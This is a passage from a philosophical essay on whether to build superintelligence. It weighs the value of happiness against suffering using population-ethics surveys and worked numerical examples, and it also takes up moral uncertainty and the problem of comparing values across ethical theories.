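These answers support three different policies. In the example with three options, building superintelligence now is best if *w* is 1.5, building it later with safeguards is best if *w* is 3, and forgoing it is best if *w* is 100. The high ratios may reflect a rule against hurting people rather than a heavy weight on suffering, so the button may not be the better guide, even though building is also an act. Most people refuse to push one person off a footbridge to save five, for example, but they don't think one death is worse than five.

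### Why a single ratio fits badly

In Study 1b, Caviola and colleagues varied the intensity of the experiences. They showed 356 people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column of the table below shows the weight on suffering that each average answer would imply if respondents took the scale literally.

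| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Share who must be happy | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 62% | 162 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |

No single weight comes close to fitting all four rows. Someone with a *w* of 3 should accept a world where 3 percent of people are in bliss and the rest are very slightly unhappy, but the average respondent wanted 62 percent in bliss. The same person should require more than 99 percent of people to be mildly happy if the rest suffer extremely, but the average respondent required only 82 percent. People seem to have thought mostly about what share of a population should be happy, then adjusted a little for intensity.

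People also gave about as much weight to happiness as to suffering when they judged the addition of one person. In Study 2a, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated how much better or worse adding one person would make it. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. A second experiment with 369 people found the same symmetry for an empty world and for one with 10 billion inhabitants.

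This is some evidence that ordinary people see value in creating happy people, and much of the case for superintelligence depends on that value. But it doesn't show that happiness can make up for anyone's misery. In *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, Magnus Vinding, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, points out that a person can welcome happy lives and still deny that they outweigh miserable ones. Respondents in these two experiments never had to accept miserable lives for the sake of happy ones.

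Many people also care about average happiness. In Study 3c, respondents preferred 1,000 people at level 100 to a billion people at level 50. In Study 3d, they tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the first 1,000, although the larger world contains nearly twice as much suffering. Hardly any philosopher would defend that choice. And when Caviola and colleagues asked about it in the abstract, respondents mostly said that adding unhappy people is bad even if they are less unhappy than everyone else.

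### When extra happy lives count for less

Vinding thinks these experiments show something more important than a ratio. In Study 3a, 789 people compared civilizations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. Some respondents compared civilizations where everyone was happy, others compared ones where everyone was unhappy, and all then compared ones where every life was neutral. A score above 4 means respondents on average preferred the larger civilization.

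| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

As the numbers grew, people stopped wanting more happy lives, and at a billion they slightly preferred the smaller civilization, while their wish for fewer unhappy lives became stronger. Vinding infers that, on popular views, preventing a huge miserable population matters more than creating a huge happy one, and that the gap may be much wider for populations spread across space. He connects this with the view, attractive to some philosophers, that each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. Derek Parfit, who founded modern population ethics, wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines". He also saw the appeal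 of diminishing value for happiness, but rejected it because of its implications.

The neutral column weakens Vinding's inference. Respondents also liked neutral civilizations less when they were very large, and several mentioned crowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. If we subtract the neutral scores, the preference for more happy lives falls from 0.47 to 0.23 as the populations grow, and the preference for fewer unhappy lives falls from 1.61 to 1.16. Respondents still cared more about the unhappy lives at every size, but the growing concern about unhappy lives before this adjustment may mostly reflect a growing dislike of crowding.

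Still, many people find the view plausible on its own merits, and it completely changes the choice about superintelligence. Suppose that suffering counts in full, but an amount of happiness H counts as 5H/(H + 5), which rises quickly at first but never reaches 5. Suppose also that the amounts are certain, since a curve like this also changes how a person should treat gambles. Each future in the table has ten times as much happiness as suffering.

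| Happiness | Suffering | What the happiness counts for | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.76 | −5.24 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.98 | −95.02 |

A person with this view should build superintelligence if it would add 0.1 units of happiness and 0.01 of suffering, but forgo it if it would add 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Anyone with a single fixed weight would treat the two cases alike, because the break-even weight on suffering is 10 in both.

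Once a future is large, improving the ratio of happiness to suffering hardly helps. If R is that ratio, building is worthwhile only when suffering is below 5 − 5/R units. The limit is 4.5 units at a ratio of 10 and 4.995 at a ratio of 1,000. Safeguards therefore have to keep the absolute amount of suffering below 5 units, however large the civilization becomes. Building later with safeguards, which yields 80 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, scores about 3.7 and is the best of the three options. If the same plan led to a civilization ten times as large, it would score about −5, and forgoing would be better.

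### Whether to subtract before or after bending the curve

These results depend on how we combine the good and the bad. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss two ways to do this in "No Easy Eutopia", a 2025 essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* about how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit can put the good and the bad through separate curves and then add the results, much as in the table, or subtract the bad from the good first and put the remainder through a single curve.

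Subtracting suffering from happiness first gives a very different result. With 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, the remainder is 90, which counts as 4.74, so building is clearly better than forgoing. When the outcomes are certain, a person who subtracts first will agree with the classical utilitarian about whether to build, because the value is positive whenever happiness exceeds suffering.

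But Moorhouse and MacAskill find this method strange for very large worlds. A world with a million units of happiness and a million of suffering scores zero. Adding just 45 units of happiness raises the score to 4.5, nine tenths of the maximum. It is hard to believe that such a small addition could turn a world no better than an empty one into a near-utopia, with all that suffering still in it.

Counting good and bad separately also has a problem, because a tiny proportion of bad can greatly reduce a civilization's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilization spread across 10^22 stars, in which one part in 10^22 is bad. Suppose that a flourishing society around a single star would get at least halfway to the upper limit on good, and that the view treats good and bad symmetrically. A single star's worth of bad things would then get at least halfway to the limit on bad, and the whole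 civilization would achieve less than half of its potential value. If badness has no limit, bad things could reduce that value even more. But a limit on badness seems wrong, because it would allow people in a world already close to the limit to add any amount of misery in return for a few good things. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest that keeping good and bad separate, with no real limit on the bad, may be the least implausible view of this kind.

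That is close to Vinding's view, but it leaves open whose happiness the curve counts. If it counts all the happiness in the universe, and there are many alien civilizations, humanity's share may be so small that the curve is practically a straight line over it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such a view behaves in practice like one with no limit. But the line can be very shallow, which matters if suffering still counts in full. With 100 units of happiness already existing elsewhere, a little extra happiness is worth only about 1/441 of its usual value, so the person would act as if *w* were 441. With 1,000 units elsewhere, *w* would be about 40,000. Whether humanity should build superintelligence would then depend on how many happy aliens there are, which is a good reason to doubt this version.

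MacAskill has since proposed a different reason why extra happy lives might matter less. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) suggests that a good experience adds less value when many others almost like it already exist. On this view, a future filled with copies of the same blissful minds would soon reach a limit in value, but a varied one could become much better. By default, MacAskill treats bad experiences the same way, so another torment adds little badness once there have been enough nearly identical ones. He admits that some of the implications for very bad worlds are "hard to stomach". The obvious alternative for someone who likes the idea of variety but can't accept those implications is to let only the value of happiness level off, which brings back the preference for forgoing large futures.

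### Risking some people's agony for other people's pleasure

Common-sense morality also contains rules about how we may treat people, and one of them gives a reason against building superintelligence that doesn't depend on an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, starts with the case of driving a badly injured person to the hospital, somewhat faster than is safe for pedestrians, to save them from chronic pain. That seems right if the added danger is small, but it seems wrong to put pedestrians in the same danger only to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

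The extra pleasure is what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He thinks it is especially hard to justify risking severe harm for a pure benefit when the people at risk haven't agreed to it, won't receive the benefit and don't make the decision. The victims in a horrific far future would have no say in the gamble, and the happy people it was meant to create would have lived in a different future that never happened. So even a favorable ratio of happiness to suffering would not be enough to justify the risk.

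Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" draws on a similar intuition. Everyone in Omelas has a wonderful life on condition that one child lives in filth and misery in a basement. Many readers think no number of wonderful lives makes this acceptable, and Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* uses the story to question whether good lives can justify bad ones. But the child's misery is certain, and the citizens know their happiness depends on it. Future suffering might instead be an unlikely accident that everyone was trying to prevent, and people judge accidents less harshly.

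An absolute rule would forbid too much, including driving to parties and setting off fireworks, because each puts strangers at a small risk of terrible injury. Knutsson notes that fun may also relieve boredom or frustration, so it isn't always a pure benefit, but few people think this is why driving to a party is permissible. The rule is more believable if it demands stronger reasons when the possible harm is worse and the benefit is pure. It then works like an extra weight on suffering, and people have to decide how large that weight should be.

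Some benefits of superintelligence also aren't pure. If it cured painful diseases, building it would be like both the drive to the hospital and the joyride. Someone who accepts the rule could support building it for the cures, if they alone were worth the risk. Knutsson himself concludes that people should generally limit efforts to create a good future to those that don't raise the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. His conclusion would allow a superintelligence that was expected to reduce that risk. He also mentions that failing to create someone may not count as imposing a risk in the same way, which would make forgoing superintelligence easier to defend than building it, though he doesn't rely on this.

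### Common-sense reasons to build

Most people feel a stronger duty to those who already exist than to those who might. A parent whose child has an incurable disease would have an obvious reason to want superintelligence soon, and nobody would call the child's recovery a pure benefit. This duty can tip the balance toward building now, even if happiness in new lives has sharply diminishing value. Suppose that 6 of the 100 units of happiness from building now would go to people alive today and count in full, and that the diminishing-value curve applies only to the other 94. The happiness is then worth about 10.7, slightly more than the 10 units of suffering. The argument is weaker if less powerful AI could provide most of the same cures.

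Many people also care about humanity's future for reasons beyond how anyone feels. Caviola and colleagues give the example of Van Gogh, whose life many people think was worth living because of what he achieved, even if he suffered more than he enjoyed. In Study 3a, the median ideal size for a civilization where everyone is unhappy was 100 people, although zero would seem the obvious answer. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may want humanity to continue for its own sake. Forgoing superintelligence wouldn't end humanity, but it might rule out discoveries and ways of life that people would be sorry to lose. Knutsson replies that innocent people have already suffered for national glory, and that it is hard to see why the glory of a whole civilization would be a better excuse. His reply is convincing when people offer achievement as compensation for torture, but much less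 so when the risk of torture is small and people are working to reduce it.

People also tend to distrust drastic conclusions. When a short argument about the exchange rate between happiness and suffering ends with a permanent ban on a technology that might cure most diseases, many people will suspect a mistake before they accept the ban. That is often wise, because a small error in a premise can reverse the result. But gambling with astronomical amounts of suffering to fill the galaxy with happy minds is at least as drastic. This distrust mostly favors options that keep a mistake in either direction small, and building superintelligence later with safeguards does that better than building it now.

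### How far to trust these intuitions

People are bad at responding to large numbers, a failing known as scope neglect. In one well-known experiment, people were willing to pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, but this doesn't mean the extra birds are worthless. Similarly, if people see little difference between 1 billion and 10 billion happy lives, the reason may be the limits of their imagination rather than the value of the lives. In Study 3b of *Population ethical intuitions*, only about a third of respondents could work out the total happiness of 4,000 people at level 60, and even fewer could do the same for unhappiness.

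This is a serious objection to using the surveys as evidence that happy lives have diminishing value. It doesn't refute the view itself, which some philosophers hold after careful thought. It also helps classical utilitarians less than they might hope, because people neglect scope when they think about suffering too. If we corrected both errors, happiness and suffering might each count in proportion to their amounts. We would then be back to a single weight, but we still wouldn't know what it is.

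People's judgments about this trade may be biased in either direction. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution may have made people more sensitive to bad events than to good ones, which could make suffering seem worse than it is. Vinding gives evidence for the opposite bias. People recall more good events than bad ones, which psychologists call the Pollyanna principle. In a small pilot by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, students answered questions on their phones at random moments, and 72 percent of the time they would not have wanted to relive the experience they had just had. Metzinger doesn't treat the result as significant, and a moment can be worth having without being worth repeating. Still, the result suggests that people who call their lives good may be overlooking much of their experience.

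The sample is also biased. Caviola and colleagues paid most respondents less than 50 cents to imagine torture while sitting at a screen, and presumably none of them was in agony at the time. People in extreme pain might give very different answers, though they might also be unable to take distant happiness seriously.

So the surveys are decent evidence that many people give suffering some extra weight, but weak evidence about how much. They are more useful for checking one's own intuitions. Someone who wants 1.5 happy lives for each miserable one when judging a world, but 100 when creating it, doesn't have a settled exchange rate like Anna's and is closer to Ben, who has some credence in several different weights.

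## Expected choiceworthiness and the credence needed to forgo superintelligence

Anna can decide about superintelligence by comparing her weight on suffering with R, the happiness-to-suffering ratio. Ben is torn between a weight of 1 and a weight of 1,000, so he first has to combine his two theories. One way is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted average from the first section. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. For an option A, the average is

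EC(A) = *p*₁ × CW₁(A) + *p*₂ × CW₂(A) + … + *p*ₙ × CWₙ(A).

Here *p*₁ is his credence in theory 1, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A under that theory.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule partly because it lets people hedge. In their example, Susan has to choose between three medicines and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Medicine A is fine if their welfare doesn't matter but extremely wrong if it does, medicine C is the reverse, and medicine B is slightly wrong either way. B seems the sensible choice, yet someone who always followed a single theory would never pick it. For Ben, building later with safeguards has a similar appeal because it ranks second on both of his theories.

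They also argue that moral doubt should work like any other doubt. Suppose someone offers you a dollar if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit couldn't have been different, but until you work it out, the offer is worth 10 cents to you. Similarly, suppose Sophie is sure that eating a person would be wrong but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) also find the approach very plausible, partly because the alternatives have serious problems.

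These are good arguments for taking the stakes into account, but they help Ben only if he can compare how much is at stake under the two theories.

### Two ways to match Ben's theories

In the example with three options, building superintelligence now scored 90 under classical utilitarianism and −9,900 under the view that weighs suffering 1,000 to 1. Those scores assume that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views. If we divide every score on the weighted view by 1,000, a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views instead, and the order of the options on the weighted view and the proportions between their scores stay the same.

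Suppose Ben's credence in the weighted view is 10 percent. His expected choiceworthiness is then as follows.

| Option | If the views agree on the value of happiness | If the views agree on the badness of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −909 | 80.0 |
| Build later with safeguards | −20.9 | 71.0 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 |

Ben's credences are the same in both columns, but he should forgo superintelligence if the views agree about happiness and build it now, without waiting for the safeguards, if they agree about suffering.

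The general thresholds below are our own derivation. Let *q* be Ben's credence in the weighted view, and let H and S be the happiness and suffering that building would add. If the views agree on happiness, the expected choiceworthiness of building is

(1 − *q*)(H − S) + *q*(H − *w*S) = H − [1 + *q*(*w* − 1)]S.

Ben therefore acts exactly like someone who is sure of a single view with a weight of 1 + *q*(*w* − 1). If the views agree on suffering instead, it is

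(1 − *q*)(H − S) + *q*(H/*w* − S) = [(1 − *q*) + *q*/*w*]H − S,

and he acts like someone with a weight of 1/((1 − *q*) + *q*/*w*). With *w* at 1,000 and a credence of 50 percent, his effective weight is about 500 if he matches on happiness and about 2 if he matches on suffering.

Forgoing superintelligence has the highest expected choiceworthiness when the effective weight is above R. If *w* is greater than R, this requires Ben's credence in the weighted view to be above (R − 1)/(*w* − 1) if he matches on happiness, and above (1 − 1/R)/(1 − 1/*w*) if he matches on suffering. R is 10 when the only alternative to forgoing is building now, and 80 when humanity could also build later with safeguards.

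| Weight (*w*) | Options | Credence needed to forgo, matched on happiness | Credence needed to forgo, matched on suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Build now or forgo | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 | All three | 79.8% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | Build now or forgo | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | All three | 7.9% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | Build now or forgo | 0.09% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | All three | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Someone who matches on happiness can lower the threshold just by considering a steeper view. For someone who matches on suffering, a steeper view makes almost no difference, because the effective weight can never exceed 1/(1 − *q*). At a credence of 50 percent, it stays below 2 however large *w* is.

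The match also affects the case for caution. Building later with safeguards becomes better than building now at an effective weight of about 2.2. With *w* at 1,000, Ben reaches that weight at a credence of 0.12 percent if he matches on happiness, but he needs a credence of 55 percent if he matches on suffering. So moral uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that someone like Ben will wait for safeguards. He may have other reasons to wait, such as a less optimistic forecast for building now.

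Rozendal (2019) met the same problem in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, which asks whether it is good to prevent human extinction. The paper considers someone evenly split between the total view, which is classical utilitarianism's way of ranking outcomes, and a view on which a miserable life counts ten times as much as a happy one. In the terms used here, the effective weight is 5.5 if the two views agree on happy lives and about 1.8 if they agree on miserable ones. Rozendal thinks matching the views on miserable lives unfairly favors the total view, because a person who gives that view half their credence could then never have an effective weight above 2. But matching them on happy lives can look just as unfair to the total view, since a 1 percent credence in a weight of 1,000 then raises Ben's effective weight from 1 to 11.

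Comparing animals raises a similar problem. Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* considers someone unsure whether small brains count as much as big ones. Even a modest chance that they count equally seems to make small animals dominate the calculation, because there are so many of them. But we could equally say that more is at stake if big brains matter far more than small ones, in which case big brains may dominate. The essay concludes that no calculation can settle this when the uncertainty is moral, because different moral theories have no common unit.

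### Looking for something both theories share

A natural way to find a common unit is to use something with the same value on both theories. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable but doubts whether beauty is, so pleasure can serve as her common unit. Let *p* be her credence that beauty has no value of its own, and let one unit of beauty be the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure if beauty does have value. Clara can then value an option at its pleasure plus (1 − *p*) times its beauty. Tarsney calls theories that share enough for this kind of comparison a comparability class.

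Happiness and suffering both matter on each of Ben's theories, and no way of matching the theories can keep the value of both the same. MacAskill and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier proposal to match two theories wherever they agree on the ratios between options. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length in years, while a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, values it by the square root of its length. Both agree that giving nine more years to two 16-year-olds is twice as good as giving them to one. If we match the theories there, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If we match them on the same choice for 64-year-olds, where they also agree on the ratio, one prioritarian unit is worth nearly twice as many utilitarian units.

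Tarsney's method is more careful because it works only if the person has no doubt about the value of the shared good, and a good can appear in both theories without meeting that condition. Clara might believe in one theory because she thinks value is an objective feature of certain experiences, and in the other because she thinks value depends on what people care about. A unit of pleasure could then matter more on one theory than on the other. MacAskill and colleagues object that Tarsney assumes people already have beliefs about how theories compare, which a sceptic denies.

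That may be a fair complaint about a general theory, but Ben can still usefully ask himself which value seems the same to him whichever theory is true. If a good day with friends seems equally valuable either way, and he is unsure only about how bad agony is, he should match on happiness. If agony seems equally bad either way, and he is unsure whether joy is worth much, he should match on suffering. Someone whose other theory is the absolute view, on which happiness has no value of its own, can only match on suffering.

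### Amplified theories on a universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues think choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. Everything in one possible world could be twice as heavy as in another, with all the proportions the same. Similarly, on their view, two moral theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio while twice as much was at stake under one of them. They call the theory with the higher stakes an amplified version of the other.

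One of their examples is Ursula, who starts out believing that wrong acts are ten times as wrong as wrong omissions, and comes to believe that they are equally wrong. She might now think omissions are worse than she had thought, and feel horror at all the people she has let die. Or she might think acts are less bad than she had thought, and feel less blame toward people who have killed. These are plainly different changes of mind, even though both lead to the same ratio.

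A classical utilitarian who comes to give suffering a weight of 1,000 could also change in either way. They might feel horror at all the agony they used to think happiness could justify, which suggests that their old and new views agree on happiness. Or they might feel disappointed that the joys they hoped for now seem trivial, which suggests that the views agree on suffering.

The argument that changed their mind also matters, since MacAskill and colleagues think people should change their beliefs as little as a new argument allows. Many arguments for suffering-focused views start from torture and conclude that nothing could be worse. These make suffering more important without changing the importance of happiness. Others suggest that pleasure merely relieves boredom or craving, so they make happiness less important. Someone persuaded by arguments about torture therefore needs much less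 credence to forgo superintelligence than someone persuaded by doubts about pleasure, even if both end up with the same *w*.

A comparison with doubts about facts supports the same conclusion. Suppose Ben were unsure how intensely digital minds feel. A 10 percent chance that their agony was 1,000 times as intense as he thought would raise expected suffering about a hundredfold, so he should forgo superintelligence. A 10 percent chance that their joy was a thousandth as intense as he thought would lower expected happiness by only about a tenth, so he should build it. Nobody would find it odd that these two possibilities have such different consequences.

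Still, both matches are hard to believe when *w* is 1,000 and applies to all suffering. If the views agree on happiness, a headache may be 1,000 times as bad as Ben thought. If they agree on suffering, a wonderful afternoon may be worth a thousandth of what he thought. Most people are more confident about headaches and afternoons than about either theory, so they might prefer something in between. Let *k* be the value of a unit of happiness on the weighted view, compared with its value on classical utilitarianism. Matching on happiness makes *k* equal to 1, and matching on suffering makes it 1/*w*. For any *w* above R, forgoing wins when

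*q*/(1 − *q*) > (R − 1)/(*k*(*w* − R)).

If happiness is about 32 times less valuable on the weighted view and suffering about 32 times worse, Ben should forgo superintelligence at a credence of 22 percent when the only alternative is building it now. If the safeguarded option is available, he needs a credence of 73 percent. This compromise isn't uniquely correct, but it splits the adjustment evenly between happiness and suffering.

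Ben could also be unsure about the match itself. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that he divide his credence among versions of each theory with different stakes, and they think he can give very little credence to versions with absurdly high stakes. This is sensible, but an even split between the two matches isn't enough to set the threshold, which also depends on which theory's stakes he holds fixed. Suppose he is sure of the stakes under classical utilitarianism, and thinks the weighted view is equally likely to match it on happiness or on suffering. With all three options available, he should forgo superintelligence if his total credence in the weighted view is above about 15 percent. If he is instead sure of the stakes under the weighted view and evenly split about those under classical utilitarianism, the threshold is about 98 percent.

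This is because the version with higher stakes dominates each average. That is a version of the weighted view in the first case and a version of classical utilitarianism in the second. So Ben also has to decide which theory's stakes he is unsure about, and an argument about the right ratio of happiness to suffering doesn't help him decide that.

### Letting Ben set the match

Constructivists think that comparisons between theories result from an ideal process of deliberation by the uncertain person, and that there is no independent fact for Ben to discover. Greaves and Ord describe a permissive view, subjectivism, on which everyone must settle on some standard of comparison but may choose from a wide range.

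Ben could then work backward from his judgments about what to do. Suppose he decides, after careful thought, that he would forgo superintelligence at a credence of 30 percent if the only alternative were building it now. This implies that *k* is about 0.02 and that, with the safeguarded option available, he should forgo only if his credence is above 80 percent. If that seems far too high to him, he has to revise one of his judgments.

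MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backward. Suppose Kate has a 20 percent credence that she is strongly obliged to give much of her money to the very poor. It seems right for her to give, but only because we can already see that much more is at stake if the obligation is real. This is a good objection where the comparison of stakes is obvious, as it is for Kate. Ben's comparison isn't obvious, and a procedure that at least makes him consistent would be an improvement. But the procedure would give no reason to prefer his standard to that of someone who required a credence of 5 percent or 95 percent, which is awkward when the decision affects everyone.

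Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, would have Ben ask how much he wants each option, supposing that a given theory is true. These desires can reflect a compromise between his moral commitments and his own interests. Because they are all one person's desires, they also put every theory on a common scale, including theories that consist of rules and assign no numerical values, such as the Ten Commandments. Supposing that suffering counts a thousand times as much, Ben probably wouldn't want to forgo superintelligence a thousand times as strongly, so his threshold would be higher than if he matched on happiness.

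The proposal makes good sense for personal choices, where people do balance morality against other aims, but it is less attractive for deciding whether to forgo superintelligence. Someone with a painful disease might badly want superintelligence whichever moral theory is true, and would then need a far higher credence to forgo it than a healthy person with the same moral beliefs. That could be a reasonable guide to how the sick person will choose, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know what moral uncertainty alone supports.

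### If there is no correct match

Hedden argues in *Does MITE Make Right?* that no principled way of matching theories exists, which may explain why all these proposals fail. Consider someone unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If we simply use the total as the score on one theory and the average as the score on the other, the person should support the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916 percent sure that only the average matters. Multiplying every score on the average view by a large number would lower that figure, but any choice of number looks arbitrary. Hedden accepts that we could use some judgments about what uncertain people should do to derive others, much as Ben derived 80 percent from 30 percent, but doubts that the rule can do more.

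Tarsney replies that failures in some cases don't show that comparison is always impossible. MacAskill and colleagues add that people compare moral views all the time. Everyone understands, for example, the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big companies was only mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous. These replies show that some comparisons make sense, but Ben's is harder than Laura's. She has changed her mind about one kind of act, and the rest of her morality provides a scale for measuring the change. Ben's two theories contain only happiness and suffering, so if he doubts the exchange rate between the two, he has nothing else to measure them by.

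Real people have other moral beliefs, and these can help. If Ben is confident about how bad it is to break a serious promise, he can ask how much agony he would have to prevent, or how much joy he would have to create, to justify breaking one under each theory. His answers might show whether he thinks agony matters more on the weighted view or joy matters less. He may have no firm answers, but he would have to try the comparison to find out.

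Even a complete sceptic can advise Ben when both theories rank building above forgoing, or both rank it below, because this advice doesn't require a common unit. Rozendal calls the range of futures where the theories disagree the "disagreement zone", which for Ben is any R between 1 and 1,000. Outside that range, a better forecast is enough to settle whether he should build.

Inside the zone, we can still narrow the problem if we accept that the right match lies between agreement on happiness and agreement on suffering. A match outside that range would make happiness and suffering both more important on the weighted view, or both less, and none of the usual arguments for giving suffering extra weight supports either. On that assumption, with all three options available, Ben should not forgo superintelligence if his credence in the weighted view is below 7.9 percent, and he should if it is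 above 98.8 percent. Most people who take both views seriously fall between these figures, where the answer depends on the match.

### Whether a large population settles the question

One theory might determine the result whatever common scale we use to compare the theories, because superintelligence could lead to an enormous population. Greaves and Ord show that something like this happens with several well-known views about how to rank populations. The total view ranks them by the sum of everyone's well-being, and the average view by well-being per person. On a critical-level view, each life adds its well-being minus some fixed amount, so a life that is only slightly good can make the world worse.

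Suppose the average person in a future civilization would be happy. On the total view, making that civilization a thousand times larger makes it about a thousand times as valuable. On the average view, the increase matters only to the extent that the extra people change the average, which they can do only within limits. So as populations grow, the difference in value between two options can grow without limit on the total view but not on the average view. However small a person's credence in the total view, and whatever fixed rate they use to compare value across the two views, a large enough population will make the total view determine which option has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

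Greaves and Ord find the same pattern with views on which extra people have diminishing value, and with person-affecting views, on which only people who already exist, or will exist whatever we do, matter morally. They then ask whether realistic populations are large enough. Suppose humanity would last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, each living 100 years. The present generation could lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being. This sacrifice is a small loss if only people alive today matter, but on the total view it is a gain 99 times as large. Someone unsure between the two views should therefore accept it if their credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their credence in the person-affecting view.

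The ratio is far more extreme for settling space. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 new planets, each settled for 200,000 years by a tenth of Earth's population with half our quality of life. Even if getting there lowered everyone's quality of life by 10 percent for a century, a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the total view would be enough to favor settlement. Both calculations assume that the two views agree on the value of well-being for people already alive. If we match the theories by variance instead, the result is much less certain.

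Critical-level views also keep their influence as populations grow. Greaves and Ord show that several of them together act like a single view with an average critical level. For example, 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a view with a critical level of 0.5 act like 50 percent credence in a view with a level of 0.1. If superintelligence led to 800 digital minds with 0.1 units of happiness each, their 80 units would then add no value, and a single miserable life would make forgoing superintelligence better. Greaves and Ord expect that future lives would usually be well above any plausible average level. That is reasonable for the flourishing futures people hope for, but less so if someone created huge numbers of very simple minds.

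### Why size doesn't silence a suffering-focused view

A rival moral view could outweigh classical utilitarianism's case for building superintelligence. Greaves and Ord say this requires the amount by which the rival opposes the option favored on the total view to grow without limit as the population grows. They doubted that any serious view except critical-level views would do this in the cases they considered.

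Rozendal points out that moderate asymmetric views, which are weighted views like Ben's, can do it. Suppose building later with safeguards led to a future 1,000 times as large, with 80,000 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. If the two views are matched on happiness, the future's value would rise from 79 to 79,000 under classical utilitarianism and fall from −920 to −920,000 under the weighted view. The stakes are a thousand times higher under both views, so the threshold is still 7.9 percent when they are matched on happiness and 98.8 percent when they are matched on suffering, and only a change in R would change either figure.

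Rozendal also considers whether disagreement on this scale is too deep for averaging. When one person sees a near-utopia where another sees something close to hell, multiplying by 0.3 can feel glib. Rozendal answers that any cutoff between ordinary stakes and stakes too large to average would be arbitrary, and that the feeling is probably scope neglect. If one option is as bad as 10²³ deaths and another is as bad as 10²⁴, both are unimaginable, but the second is worse by the equivalent of 900 billion trillion deaths. This is a good answer for someone who already has a match they trust. For anyone else, large stakes make a mistaken match more harmful, which is a sound reason to feel uneasy about the average.

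MacAskill and colleagues likewise deny that one theory's dominance counts against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That small risk would have dominated any calculation until physicists ruled it out, but it would have been absurd to respond by deciding that destroying the planet wouldn't be so bad. Similarly, if Ben has good reason to match on happiness, he can't reject the match just because the resulting threshold of 7.9 percent seems low.

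Bounded views, which limit how much can be at stake, do lose their influence, and much of common-sense morality may be bounded. Suppose someone has 90 percent credence in a common-sense view that supports building later with safeguards because of the cures it would bring to people alive today. On that view the cures are worth 50 units, however large the future is. The person splits the other 10 percent evenly between classical utilitarianism and a view that gives suffering a weight of 1,000, and all three views agree on the value of happiness. In the original example, the expected choiceworthiness of building later is about 3, so this person should build. If the same plan led to a future ten times as large, it would be about −375, and they should forgo superintelligence despite being 90 percent confident in a view that favors building it.

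This can also work the other way. Suppose the common-sense view opposes building by the same 50 units, perhaps because of a rule against gambling with other people's lives, and the person matches classical utilitarianism and the weighted view on suffering. They should then forgo superintelligence in the original example, but build it if the future were 100 times as large.

In both cases, the person acts as if their credence were evenly split between classical utilitarianism and the weighted view. For very large futures, the suffering-focused share of a person's credence in views whose stakes keep growing is therefore what matters. Someone who gives 9 percent to classical utilitarianism, 1 percent to the weighted view and the rest to bounded views has an effective *q* of 10 percent, not 1 percent. With all three options available, that is enough to forgo superintelligence if they match the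 two views on happiness, but far too little if they match them on suffering.

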